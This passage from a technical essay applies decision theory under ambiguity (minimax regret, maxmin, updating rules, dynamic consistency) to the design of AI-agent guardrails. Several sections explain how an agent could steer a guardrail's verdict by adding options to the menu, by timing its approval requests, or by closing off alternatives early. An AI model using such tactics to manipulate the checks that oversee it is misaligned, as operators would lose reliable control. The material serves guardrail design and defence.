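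| Action | M1 | M2 | M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 0 | 185 | 185 |
| Staged release | 40 | 10 | 105 | 105 |
| Block | 100 | 60 | 85 | 100 |
| Countermeasure | 160 | 120 | 0 | 160 |

The guardrail now blocks the update instead of staging it, although it doesn't use the countermeasure. Economists call this menu dependence. It is especially odd here because the staged release would beat each of the other three actions in a pairwise comparison. Choosing by pairwise comparison isn't a general solution because, as Anderson and Zachary note, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

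A defender of the rule could argue that the countermeasure is relevant because, if there is a good response to M3, failing to prepare for M3 is a more serious mistake than it seemed. That would be a good reason for using the countermeasure, but not for moving from the staged release to Block. Block doesn't obtain the 85 either, and it is still only 20 better than the staged release under M3.

#### When the agent supplies the options

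Menu dependence is a more serious fault when the system being checked by the guardrail also supplies the list of options. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could game a planner who uses minimax regret to choose between their projects. An AI agent could similarly game a guardrail by proposing several versions of an action.

The countermeasure pushed the guardrail towards caution, but an agent can also push it towards risk. Suppose the agent proposes a reckless installation that is worth 200 under M1, 100 under M2 and −300 under M3. Its largest regret is 300, so the guardrail won't choose it. But the proposal raises the benchmark under M1 to 200, which increases the staged release's largest regret to 140 and leaves Allow's at 100. The guardrail therefore chooses Allow and installs the update everywhere. Halpern and Leung have a similar example in which a delivery robot has fallen down some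 stairs and can continue, go back or check its cargo for damage. Checking has the smallest regret at first, but adding a gamble with twice the stakes of continuing makes continuing beat checking.

This doesn't require bad intent. An agent that tries to be helpful by listing more alternatives can change the decision in the same way.

Under minimax regret, an option can affect the choice between the others only if it is strictly the best option under at least one model, so an agent can't change the decision by adding obviously inferior proposals. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which people switch to an option after seeing a clearly worse version of it. But this protection doesn't cover the countermeasure, which is the best option under M3, or the reckless installation, which is the best under M1 and M2.

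A harm limit would remove the reckless installation if the guardrail applies the limit before it calculates the benchmark, but it might not remove the countermeasure. A more thorough solution is to calculate the benchmark from a fixed list of actions that the agent can't change. If the list is Allow, the staged release and Block, the staged release keeps its largest regret of 40 whatever else the agent proposes. But if the agent finds an action better than any on the list, regret no longer measures the shortfall from the best *available* action, so the operator would need to review the list regularly.

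Menu dependence also has a theoretical benefit. Under minimax regret, mixing every action on the menu with the same additional action, in the same proportion, never changes which is best. Maxmin guarantees this only when the additional action has a sure payoff. For a closely related reason, unrelated losses can change a maxmin guardrail's decision but not a minimax-regret guardrail's. A designer who wants the choice between two actions to be independent of the other options has to give up this invariance to mixing or return to averaging.

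### Giving unlikely models less influence

M3 has a posterior weight of only 10%, but ordinary minimax regret gives its regret the same weight as M1's. Halpern and Leung propose multiplying each model's regret by a weight between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1 for the most credible model. The guardrail then chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Halpern and Leung apply the weights to state-by-state regret, but the method works the same way for model-by-model regret.

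Dividing the posterior weights in the server example by the largest one gives 1 for M1, 0.5 for M2 and about 0.17 for M3. Allow's largest weighted regret is 17, compared with 40 for the staged release and 100 for Block, so the guardrail allows the update. If M1 remains twice as likely as M2, the guardrail switches to the staged release when M3's posterior weight passes about 21%, and to Block at about 77%. Averaging makes the same switches at 27% and 74%. In this example, weighting brings minimax regret close to averaging, so a designer who distrusts the weights would gain little from using the weighted rule.

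Weights help more when evidence keeps arriving. In the robot example, either one or ten of the 1,000 cupcakes are broken. Someone reports that the first 100 are fine, which is much more likely if only one is broken. A rule that treats the two hypotheses as an unweighted set can't use this report, because it rules out neither hypothesis. Halpern and Leung multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the evidence, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39, and the robot continues instead of stopping to check. As evidence from a stable source accumulates, the weights concentrate on the model closest to the truth, and the rule becomes ordinary maximisation of expected payoff. The rule needs no credibility cut-off, so models lose influence gradually instead of being dropped.

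The source of the weights still matters. If M3 is split into two nearly identical models with 5% each, posterior weights halve its influence, and Allow's weighted regret drops from 17 to 8. Starting every model at a weight of 1 and adjusting the weights only on the evidence avoids this, but a far-fetched model then keeps its full influence as long as it fits the data.

#### Why weight the regret and not the payoff

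Dominitz and Manski study weights of this kind in their 2026 paper, where a weight expresses how far a possibility belongs on the list at all. The weights need not add up to 1, so changing one doesn't force a change in the others. The paper proposes three tests for a reasonable rule:

- It should never rank an action below another that is no better under any model and worse under some.
- Models with a weight of zero should have no effect.
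- If the rule chooses the best action under some model, giving that model more weight shouldn't change this.

Weighted regret and weighted averages pass all three tests, but weighted maxmin can fail the last two. Suppose every payoff is positive and one model has a weight of 0 because it is impossible. Its weighted payoffs are all 0, lower than any other number in the table, so weighted maxmin treats it as the worst case for every action. Weighted regret avoids this because 0 is the best possible regret.

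The paper also allows some weight on a possibility that nobody has described, if the decision-maker can bound the payoffs there. Suppose M1, M2 and M3 all have a weight of 1, and the worst unlisted possibility is that the update is certain to cause harm. The regrets there are 900 for Allow, 940 for the staged release and 0 for Block. With a weight of 0.05 on this possibility, the staged release's largest weighted regret is 47 and the guardrail still chooses it. Once the weight passes about 0.11, the guardrail blocks the update. Dominitz and Manski present this as a way to make the precautionary principle precise. A designer can calculate how much weight on the unknown would justify refusing, although the choice of weight remains a matter of judgement.

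### Learning from evidence

Maxmin selects blocking the server update over testing it, even if the tests are free. Minimax regret favors testing. The plan to install the update everywhere only after 20 clean tests has a largest regret of about 33, compared with 40 for the staged release. Requiring eight tests instead reduces the largest regret to about 17. More tests make it less likely that a dangerous update gets through under M3, but more likely that the guardrail rejects a worthwhile one under M2, and eight is the best compromise. These regrets are for whole plans, calculated before any test results arrive.

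*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a similar contrast for a planner who knows how well an existing policy works but can judge a proposed replacement only by votes. The votes can never rule out that the new policy is worse, so a planner using maxmin keeps the old one whatever the result. A planner using minimax regret adopts the new policy if enough people prefer it.

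Che, Li and Luo (2026) examine this difference in *Learning Against Nature*. In their basic model, a decision-maker has to judge which of two equally likely states is true, using signals that are each correct with a fixed but unknown probability between 50% (useless) and 100% (perfect). Under maxmin, the worst case is that the signals are useless, so the decision-maker ignores them and keeps assigning each state a 50% probability.

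Regret here is the squared gap between the decision-maker's belief and the belief of someone who knows the signal quality. After one signal, someone who knew it was useless would still assign each state a probability of 50%, while someone who knew it was perfect would be certain of the state it favours. Ignoring the signal or trusting it completely therefore risks a regret of 0.25. A belief of 75% in the favoured state reduces the largest possible regret to 0.0625. The decision-maker now learns from the signal because ignoring good evidence adds to regret.

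#### The price of robust learning

This protection makes learning slower. When the number of signals, n, is large, the worst case is a mixture of useless signals and signals that are correct with a probability of roughly 0.5 + 0.8/√n, which is about 58% for 100 signals and 50.8% for 10,000. It would soon be clear that much more accurate signals were informative, and much less accurate ones would be safe to ignore. Because the informative signals in the worst case get closer to chance as n grows, the largest regret does not approach zero.

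If the signals have a fixed quality above 50%, the decision-maker eventually learns the truth, but the error after n signals shrinks roughly like e^(−k√n), for some constant k. For someone who knows the quality, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cn), where c is another constant. Four times as much data therefore doubles the exponent for the decision-maker but quadruples it for someone who knows the quality. In large samples, the decision-maker treats the evidence as weaker than it is, so a guardrail that learned this way would be slow to accept good evidence that an action is dangerous, as well as good evidence that it is safe.

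Minimax regret is also harder to apply when choosing a complete plan for responding to data than when choosing an action from a table. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that exact solutions are known for very few such problems, and proposes a method for approximating them.

The benefit that Che and colleagues found also depends on choosing the rule for interpreting the signals before seeing any of them. If the decision-maker saw the data first and then considered the worst signal quality for that result, the largest regret would not fall as the sample grew.

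## How new evidence can reverse a guardrail's plan

In the server-update example, the plan with the smallest maximum regret was to run eight tests and install the update everywhere if all eight were clean. Suppose the guardrail gets eight clean results and applies minimax regret again before installing. Under M3, a full installation still causes harm with probability 20%, because clean tests don't change that probability. As long as M3 stays in the credible set, the payoff table is the same as before the tests, so the guardrail abandons its plan and chooses the staged release.

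A credibility cut-off can prevent this reversal. M3's posterior weight falls to about 2% after eight clean tests, so any κ above that excludes M3. Another kind of reversal is harder to prevent and can affect all four rules.

### Two reasonable requirements

Dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best before evidence arrives is still judged best afterward. Consequentialism requires that a choice made after the evidence arrives depends only on what can still happen. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* lists what the choice therefore can't depend on: missed payoffs, events that didn't occur and actions already taken.

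Operators have good reasons to want both. Dynamic consistency lets them approve a plan and expect the guardrail to carry it out. Consequentialism lets an auditor check a decision from the current situation, without reconstructing everything that led up to it.

Whether a guardrail meets these requirements depends partly on how it updates its models. The usual method for a set of models is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule within each model separately and discards only the models that assigned the evidence zero probability. As in the example of the delivery robot's cupcakes, this method never gives one surviving model more weight than another, even if that model predicted the evidence much better.

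### An anomaly with three explanations

Suppose a monitoring system reports an anomaly in a company's database. The cause is a wrong configuration with probability exactly 1/3. The other possible causes are corrupted data and a sensor glitch. Their probabilities add up to 2/3, but the split between them is unknown. The credible set contains every possible split.

A test will show whether the cause is a glitch. If it isn't, the guardrail can have the agent restore the old configuration or quarantine the data. It has to pick one of these and can't choose at random. Each response fixes only its own problem. If the cause is a glitch, nothing is really wrong and either response works. A response that works is worth 1 and one that fails is worth 0:

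| Response | Wrong configuration | Corrupted data | Sensor glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quarantine | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before the test, the quarantine plan succeeds with probability 2/3, whatever the split between corrupted data and glitches. The restore plan succeeds with probability 1 if there are no corrupted data, but only 1/3 if there are no glitches. A guardrail using maxmin therefore chooses to quarantine.

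Now the test rules out a glitch. If the split put all the probability on corrupted data, the configuration is at fault with probability 1/3. If it put all the probability on glitches, the configuration must be at fault. Restoring therefore succeeds with a probability between 1/3 and 1, and quarantining with a probability between 0 and 2/3. Restoring has the better worst case, 1/3 rather than 0, so a guardrail using maxmin now restores. The choice wouldn't have mattered if the test had found a glitch, so the plan could only affect the outcome if the test ruled one out, and in that case the guardrail abandons it.

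The other rules behave similarly:

| Rule | Quarantine, before | Restore, before | Quarantine, after | Restore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Smooth ambiguity, θ = 3 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Largest regret, state by state (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Averaging | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

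**Alpha-maxmin** reverses its plan for every α above 1/2. Before the test, the restore plan scores 1 − 2α/3, which is less than the quarantine plan's 2/3 only if α is above 1/2. After the test, restoring scores 1/3 more than quarantining for every α. A guardrail with α below 1/2 avoids the reversal only because it prefers to restore from the start.

**Smooth ambiguity** needs weights, which are 50% for each extreme split in the table. Ruling out a glitch is three times as likely if there are no glitches as if there are no corrupted data, so the weights become 75% and 25%, respectively. With these starting weights, the guardrail still switches for every θ above 0, so making it less averse to ambiguity doesn't help unless it stops being averse altogether.

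**Minimax regret** reverses the plan when regret is measured against perfect foresight, which always picks a response that works. When regret is calculated separately for each model, the two plans tie before the test, each with a largest regret of 1/3, and restoring clearly wins afterwards. If restoring carried a slightly higher loss than quarantining, say by 0.05, quarantining would win before the test and the guardrail would reverse its plan here too.

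**Averaging** doesn't reverse the plan. The table puts a weight of 60% on the split with no glitches, but the ranking would also stay the same after the test with any other starting weight, as long as the guardrail updates that weight by Bayes' rule.

This example is Ellsberg's urn with different labels. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) show the same reversal on the urn itself, with a narrower range for the unknown colours. Their range corresponds to a probability of corrupted data between 1/6 and 1/2. Quarantining then has the better worst case before the test (2/3, against 1/2 for restoring), and restoring has the better one after it (2/5, against 1/3 for quarantining). Any range centred on 1/3 produces a reversal under maxmin, however narrow it is.

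### Why the test changes the answer

The quarantine plan works if the data are corrupted or if there is a glitch. Any probability that one of these causes loses, the other gains, so the plan's chance of working does not depend on the unknown split between them. Once the test rules out a glitch, quarantining works only if the data are corrupted, and the probability of that is ambiguous.

Suppose 300 of 900 anomalies come from a wrong configuration. Quarantining fails in those 300 cases, however the other 600 are split. Restoring fails whenever the data are corrupted, which could be in as many as 600 cases. Before the test, maxmin in effect compares 300 failures with 600.

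After the test, the guardrail compares failure rates among the anomalies that aren't glitches. The number of these depends on how many anomalies are glitches and how many are corrupted data. If there are no corrupted data, 300 anomalies remain and quarantining fails in all of them, a rate of 100%. If there are no glitches, 900 remain and restoring fails in 600 of them, a rate of 67%. The guardrail therefore switches to restoring, which has the lower worst-case failure rate, although it can fail twice as often in total as quarantining.

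Averaging avoids this because it uses the same weights on the splits for both responses, so the glitch branch adds the same amount to both plans and cancels out of the comparison. Maxmin evaluates each response at its own worst split, so the glitch branch can add different amounts to the two plans and may not cancel.

A test can change a guardrail's decision whatever the result. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe a case that fits a guardrail with a new and poorly understood monitor. Suppose that two-thirds of alerts are false alarms, and the monitor shows a red or green light whose connection with false alarms is completely unknown. Before the light is checked, a guardrail that minimises its worst-case error rate plans to treat the alert as false, which would be wrong a third of the time. After either colour appears, the probability of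 a false alarm could be anything from 0 to 1. This widening of the range is called dilation. The guardrail now minimises its worst-case error rate by tossing a coin, so it is predictable in advance that checking the light will make it abandon its plan.

### Why a different updating rule isn't enough

Prior-by-prior updating may be to blame, since it ignores how well each model predicted the evidence. The main alternative is maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). It keeps only the models that gave the evidence the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to those. In the anomaly example, the split with no glitches gave "not a glitch" a probability of 1, more than any other split did, so it is the only one kept. Under that split the data are corrupted with probability 2/3, so the guardrail quarantines them, as planned.

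In a variant of this case, neither response works if there is a glitch, perhaps because the faulty sensor keeps causing trouble until someone replaces it. Restoring now succeeds with probability exactly 1/3, and quarantining with a probability between 0 and 2/3, so a guardrail using maxmin plans to restore. If the test then rules out a glitch, maximum-likelihood updating again keeps only the split with no glitches, so this time the guardrail reverses its plan and quarantines the data. With prior-by-prior updating, it keeps its plan to restore.

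The two versions of the example show why no updating rule can solve the problem alone. They differ only in what happens if there is a glitch. Once the test rules out a glitch, the guardrail faces the same situation in both, so consequentialism requires the same choice. But the best plans called for different choices, so the guardrail must break one of them. The argument applies to any rule that favors known odds in both versions, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. A designer can have only two of three things at once: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and full freedom in how the guardrail responds to ambiguity. Siniscalchi's title refers to this trade-off.

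There are also compromises between the two updating rules. Halpern and Leung's work on weighted regret describes one that drops models whose likelihood, relative to the best model's, falls below a threshold. In the original anomaly example, maxmin keeps its plan if the threshold is above 1/2 and reverses it if the threshold is below 1/2. In the variant, the effect is the opposite. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) proposes a broader framework that includes both standard rules as special cases. The idea is to keep the conditional beliefs one is most confident in and give up only those one is less sure of.

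#### Rebuilding the credible set from scratch

Many guardrails will calculate a new credible set of models from the latest posterior, as the credibility cut-off does, rather than update an old set. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) shows that this can cause reversals even without a hedge like the glitch branch.

Suppose a risky action has a value of 1 if a system is healthy and −1 if it isn't, while a safe action has a value of 0.3. The guardrail's best estimate is that the system is healthy with probability 50%, and it considers 30% to 70% credible. It then gets a favourable signal that is right 80% of the time. If it updates the original range, the new range is about 63% to 90%. The risky action's worst-case expected value is then 0.26, so the guardrail chooses the safe action. But if it instead builds a new range of 70% to 90% around its updated estimate of 80%, that worst case rises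 to 0.4 and it chooses the risky action.

Each range is reasonable on its own, but the earlier plan relied on one and the later decision on the other. Yanç also proves that choosing a better formula for the range can't entirely avoid this problem. If evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can point in any direction, a method can't start with real ambiguity, always agree with Bayesian updating of its earlier ranges, and still narrow to a single answer as data accumulate. A guardrail that starts with real ambiguity and narrows to a single answer from such evidence will therefore sometimes judge its earlier plans by a different standard.

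### Options already given up

Minimax regret can also reverse a plan without new evidence, because regret depends on the available options and some of them disappear as time passes. Someone has to decide whether the benchmark for regret still includes options already given up.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, illustrate this with a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard. With numbers that fit their example, the payoffs might be:

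| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 |

On the first day, playing today and studying tomorrow has a largest regret of 4, and the other two plans each have 5, so the student chooses to play first and study tomorrow. On the second day, studying both days is no longer possible. If she leaves that option out of the benchmark, the best payoff for a hard exam falls from 7 to 3. Studying now has a largest regret of 2 and playing has 1, so she plays again. If she keeps the option in the benchmark, the largest regrets are still 4 for studying and 5 for playing, so she studies. A guardrail could reverse its plan in the same way, first letting an agent postpone a safety check until tomorrow and then letting it skip the check.

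Halpern and Leung prove that keeping all the original options in the benchmark prevents reversals as long as nothing new is learned, but new evidence can still cause them. In their version of the exam example, the student learns after the first day whether the exam is hard, and either way she abandons her plan to study. In the anomaly example, the plan chosen by state-by-state regret also reverses, even though the benchmark never changes.

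If a guardrail leaves lost options out of its benchmark, an agent can change a later verdict by using up or closing off alternatives early on. That seems a good reason to keep them in, provided that the agent couldn't add options of its own to the original list. However, consequentialists see no point in comparing a choice with something nobody can do any more, and a shorter list makes the calculation easier.

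### What reversals cost

The most obvious harm from a reversal is half-finished work. Suppose that quarantining the data requires taking them offline before the test, which lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1. A maxmin guardrail that doesn't foresee its own reversal will accept this loss, because the quarantine plan is still worth 0.57, compared with 1/3 for restoring. If the test rules out a glitch, the guardrail restores the configuration instead, and the result is 0.1 worse than if it had planned to restore from the start, whatever the cause turns out to be. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) counts such choices among the reasons for regarding ambiguity aversion as a mistake. The loss could be much larger than 0.1 if other programs fail because the data are offline.

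A guardrail that foresees the reversal may refuse useful information. If it skips the test and quarantines the data, it succeeds with probability 2/3. If it runs the test, it will restore the configuration unless there is a glitch, and the worst-case probability of success under that plan is 1/3. So it would turn down the test even if running it took no time or resources, and would give up as much as 1/3 in probability of success to avoid it. With smooth ambiguity and θ = 3, it would give up about 0.14. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds the same willingness to give something up to avoid information, using a logarithmic φ and a simpler update that leaves the weights on the models unchanged.

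In this example the test wouldn't have helped, because either response works if there is a glitch. Siniscalchi changes the example so that the information is valuable. Suppose a glitch now requires restoring the configuration, and quarantining makes it worse. Without the test, restoring has the best worst-case chance of success, 1/3. With the test, the guardrail could plan to restore if there is a glitch and quarantine if there isn't, which succeeds with probability 2/3. But a maxmin guardrail that is free to reconsider this plan will restore in both cases, so its worst-case chance is still 1/3 and it gains nothing from the test.

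#### Verdicts that depend on the order of the checks

Reversals also make the guardrail's decision depend on when the agent asks for approval. The guardrail approves quarantining the data if the agent asks before the test, but approves restoring the configuration if the agent asks after the test has ruled out a glitch. An agent that prefers one of these responses can get it by choosing when to ask, without hiding or falsifying anything.

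Another problem with some updating rules is that the order of the evidence affects which models survive. Suppose one model gave the results of two independent checks probabilities of 90% and 10%, while a rival model gave each result 80%. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first model if it processes the results in that order, and only the rival if it processes them in reverse. The two results together clearly favour the rival, which gave them a joint probability of 64%, compared with 9% under the first model.

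Prior-by-prior updating doesn't have this defect, and neither does multiplying each model's weight by the likelihood of the evidence, as Halpern and Leung prove. A guardrail that eliminates models should therefore keep the full record of evidence and recalculate from it, so that one unlucky result can't remove a model for good. Recalculation brings back the reversals that Yanç describes, but two guardrails with the same evidence will at least reach the same verdict.

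### Is it wrong to change one's mind?

Siniscalchi disputes that reversals are irrational. He argues that before the test, the decision-maker ranks plans they could commit to, while afterwards they rank the actions still open to them. Someone who has thought about both rankings and stands by them hasn't contradicted themselves. On this view, someone who refuses the test is trading what it would reveal for the ability to keep to a plan, rather than showing a dislike of information. A smoker might throw away their cigarettes for a similar reason, to keep to a plan to quit.

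This is a good defence of people, whose considered preferences deserve some respect, but a weaker one of a guardrail, which has no preferences of its own and follows a rule that a designer chose. An operator who approved a plan to quarantine the data will want a better explanation for the reversal than that the guardrail now ranks a different set of objects.

Hill (2020) argues instead, in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, that the usual examples assume the wrong plan. A decision-maker who hears "not a glitch" may earlier have expected a full diagnosis, a vague report or no report. In that case, their original choice wasn't a plan for this news, so choosing differently now doesn't break a plan. Hill also finds that, once we account for what decision-makers expected to learn, they refuse information only if it would replace other information they were going to receive.

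The argument is persuasive when evidence arrives unexpectedly, as when a user reports a fault nobody was looking for. But guardrails often order their own tests, so the possible results are known in advance. Hill's analysis implies that someone who expects only "glitch" or "not a glitch", and plans consistently for both, can't hold the set of models that produces the reversal. The designer would have to change the set, which is one of the repairs discussed in the next section.

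Grünwald and Halpern offer the most practical way to decide which choice is right. They treat a worst-case rule as a game against an adversary who picks the true model, and the best strategy depends on when the adversary picks. If the adversary picks before the test, the guardrail should quarantine the data whatever the result. If the adversary can wait for the result, restoring the configuration is the better of the two responses, and the guardrail should have planned to do so from the start. If the guardrail were allowed to choose at random, planning to toss a coin between the two responses would be better still, because that works with probability 1/2 whatever the split, while restoring guarantees only 1/3. The guardrail reverses its plan because it switches from one game to the other partway through.

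For most faults, the cause is already settled when the test runs and nothing reacts to the result, so the guardrail should keep to the plan it made before the test. If an attacker is watching the diagnostics and can still tamper with the data or the configuration, the guardrail should instead plan for the worst case after each result.

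## Ways to keep a guardrail to its plan, and what each costs

In the anomaly example, a maxmin guardrail plans to quarantine the data but restores the old configuration instead once a test has ruled out a glitch. Some repairs remove this conflict by changing the plan, so that the guardrail plans from the start to restore the configuration, while others change the later choice, so that it still quarantines the data after the test. Both kinds make the guardrail predictable, but they lead to opposite responses to the same anomaly, so a designer can't choose between them on consistency alone.

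### Enlarging the credible set

Epstein and Schneider change the plan by adding models. They call a set of models rectangular if it contains every combination of one model's forecast of the next piece of evidence with other models' forecasts of what comes after. A maxmin guardrail that updates a rectangular set prior by prior never reverses its plan. Adding the missing combinations makes any set rectangular, and the smallest rectangular set containing the original is its rectangular hull.

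The credible set in the anomaly example includes a split with no corrupted data and a split with no glitches. The hull adds the two ways of crossing them:

| Model | Probability of a glitch | Wrong configuration, if no glitch | Wrong configuration overall | Quarantine works | Restore works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrupted data | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| No glitches | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
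| Added by the hull | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Added by the hull | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 7/9 |

The worst case for quarantining falls from 2/3 to 0, while the worst case for restoring stays at 1/3. The guardrail therefore plans to restore, and still chooses to after the test. But the probability of a wrong configuration, which the evidence had fixed at 1/3, can now be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback. On Ellsberg's urn, using the hull reverses the choice that seems intuitive before the evidence arrives.

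The damage is smaller when the initial ambiguity is smaller. If the probability of corrupted data lies between 1/6 and 1/2, the probability of a wrong configuration ranges from 1/5 to 5/9 in the hull. Quarantining then has a worst case of 4/9 instead of 2/3, so it still ranks behind restoring, at 1/2.

Sometimes using the hull doesn't change the worst case. If an agent runs a series of commands, and the designer knows only that each has a 1% to 5% chance of failing whatever happened before, the set is already rectangular. The hull is also harmless when one model gives the worst forecast at every step, as M3 would if the agent installed the server update in batches. Mixing in milder forecasts can't make the worst case worse. But the hull can overstate the risk of a hedged plan, which is safe because one cause of harm becomes less likely exactly when another becomes more likely, since the hull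 doesn't preserve that link.

The hull also depends on which test comes first. If the test revealed whether the configuration was wrong, instead of whether there was a glitch, the original set would already be rectangular and the enlarged one would not. With no test, the guardrail could keep the original set and quarantine, with a worst case of 2/3. If the designer builds the hull only when a test is scheduled, the guardrail therefore has the same reason as before to avoid testing.

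#### Is the hull a principled choice?

Epstein and Schneider defend the hull by distinguishing the set of models the decision-maker considers possible from the set used to score plans, which also reflects the decision to reason backwards from later choices. The hull gives the same forecasts of each next step as the original set, so on this view it adds nothing to the decision-maker's beliefs about the world.

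*Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) goes further and derives the hull from axioms. Its example is an urn of 100 balls, with as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the mix. Suppose someone will first announce whether the ball is from the red-blue pair or the yellow-pink pair. After either announcement, the bet's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so a cautious person would rather have a sure payment of half the prize. Dynamic consistency then requires preferring the sure payment before the announcement too, even though the two options are equal on the evidence. Ceron and Vergopoulos think the evidence-based comparison is at fault, because it ignores the ambiguity that the announcement will create.

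Their axioms require the decision-maker to follow the evidence when comparing bets that the next announcement will settle, and otherwise to be as cautious as possible while staying consistent with the evidence at each stage. The hull is the only set that satisfies them, so the extra models aren't arbitrary, but this argument won't persuade everyone. A test for glitches doesn't settle whether the configuration is wrong, so the axioms don't protect the known probability of 1/3. An operator who has counted 300 configuration faults in 900 anomalies has good reason to want that probability protected.

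### Carrying ruled-out branches forward

The designer has to give up consequentialism to keep the quarantine plan. The simplest way is to keep scoring whole plans after the evidence arrives, including what they would have achieved in branches the evidence has ruled out. Savochkin and colleagues note that anyone willing to do this can always be dynamically consistent.

Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule that does the bookkeeping. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each model carries a scale, which starts at 1, and an offset, which starts at 0. An action's score under the model is

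scale × expected payoff, given the evidence + offset

When evidence arrives, the guardrail multiplies the scale by the probability the model assigned to that evidence. It adds to the offset the value the plan would have achieved in the ruled-out branches, weighted by their probability. It then chooses the action with the highest worst-case score.

In the anomaly example, either response would have worked if there had been a glitch, so the offset is the probability of a glitch under each model:

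| Model | Scale | Offset | Quarantine | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrupted data | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 = 1 |
| No glitches | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 1 × 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |
| Worst case | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

These scores are the same as before the test, so the guardrail quarantines the data as planned. Prior-by-prior updating in effect resets every scale to 1 and every offset to 0, which caused the reversal.

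The full update ends by rescaling the scores so that a sure payoff of 0 scores 0 and a sure payoff of 1 scores 1. The scores here don't need rescaling, but they do in the variant where neither response works if there is a glitch, which makes both offsets 0. In that variant, restoring has a score of 1/3 under each model and quarantining has a worst-case score of 0, so the guardrail restores, again as planned. Rescaling multiplies these scores by 3. Restoring then gets a score of 1 even though it could fail with probability 2/3, so an auditor shouldn't read the score as a probability of success.

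#### What the guardrail has to remember

The guardrail has to store a scale and an offset for each model. Because the update is linear, Aryal and colleagues need to track only a few extreme models if those describe the whole set, as the two splits do here, and updating doesn't create new extreme models. The offset depends on what the guardrail would have done in the ruled-out branches, so the guardrail also needs a record of the original plan. Anyone who can edit that record can change the verdict.

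The bigger drawback is that the guardrail's decisions are harder to audit. After the test, the guardrail faces the same situation in the original example and in the variant, but it quarantines in one and restores in the other, which operators may find hard to accept. Still, for most faults the guardrail should keep the plan it made before the test, so this repair is the natural choice for ordinary diagnostics as long as the logs are secure.

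#### Changing the models to fit the plan

Another approach uses an ordinary maxmin score after the evidence, without offsets, but adjusts the set of models so that the planned action stays best. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) applies Bayes' rule only to a subset of the original models. To stick to the quarantine plan, the guardrail could keep only the splits that gave corrupted data a probability of at least 1/3 before the test. After the test, quarantining then has a worst case of 1/2, and restoring has a worst case of 1/3. To stick to the plan to restore in the variant, the guardrail would keep only the splits that gave corrupted data a probability of at most 1/3.

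The even split survives in both cases, but Hanany and Klibanoff show, by adding a third option, that the guardrail can't always use the same prior. Suppose the agent can also make a partial repair, which is worth 0.6 if the configuration is wrong or the data are corrupted, and the same as the other two responses if there is a glitch. The best plans don't change. But to keep the partial repair from ranking highest after the test, the guardrail must now assume a prior probability of corrupted data of at least 1/2 in the original example and at most 2/9 in the variant, so no single prior works for both.

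*Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for this kind of updating, so it is practical to use. It is hard to explain, though, because the guardrail discards some models that the evidence doesn't count against, and which ones it discards depends on the options available and on what it had planned.

For smooth ambiguity, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, change the weights on the models instead of discarding any:

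new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the evidence × φ′(plan's expected payoff before) / φ′(plan's expected payoff after)

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, and both expected payoffs are those of the original plan under the model in question. Without the last fraction, this would be Bayes' rule. In the anomaly example with θ = 3 and equal starting weights, Bayes' rule gives the split with no corrupted data a weight of 25% after the test. The new rule gives it only 4%, because quarantining does badly under that split once there is no glitch. The certainty equivalent is then 0.59 for quarantining and 0.35 for restoring, so the guardrail still quarantines, as planned. In the variant, the same evidence raises the weight on that split to 71%.

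This is the only dynamically consistent rule within a large class of reweightings of Bayes' rule, and its result doesn't depend on the order in which evidence arrives. But an auditor who saw a weight of 4% would naturally conclude that the test was strong evidence against that model, although the evidence alone would have left it at 25%. For a guardrail, it seems better to leave the weights alone and keep a separate offset, so that beliefs and commitments are logged separately.

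### Planning around later choices

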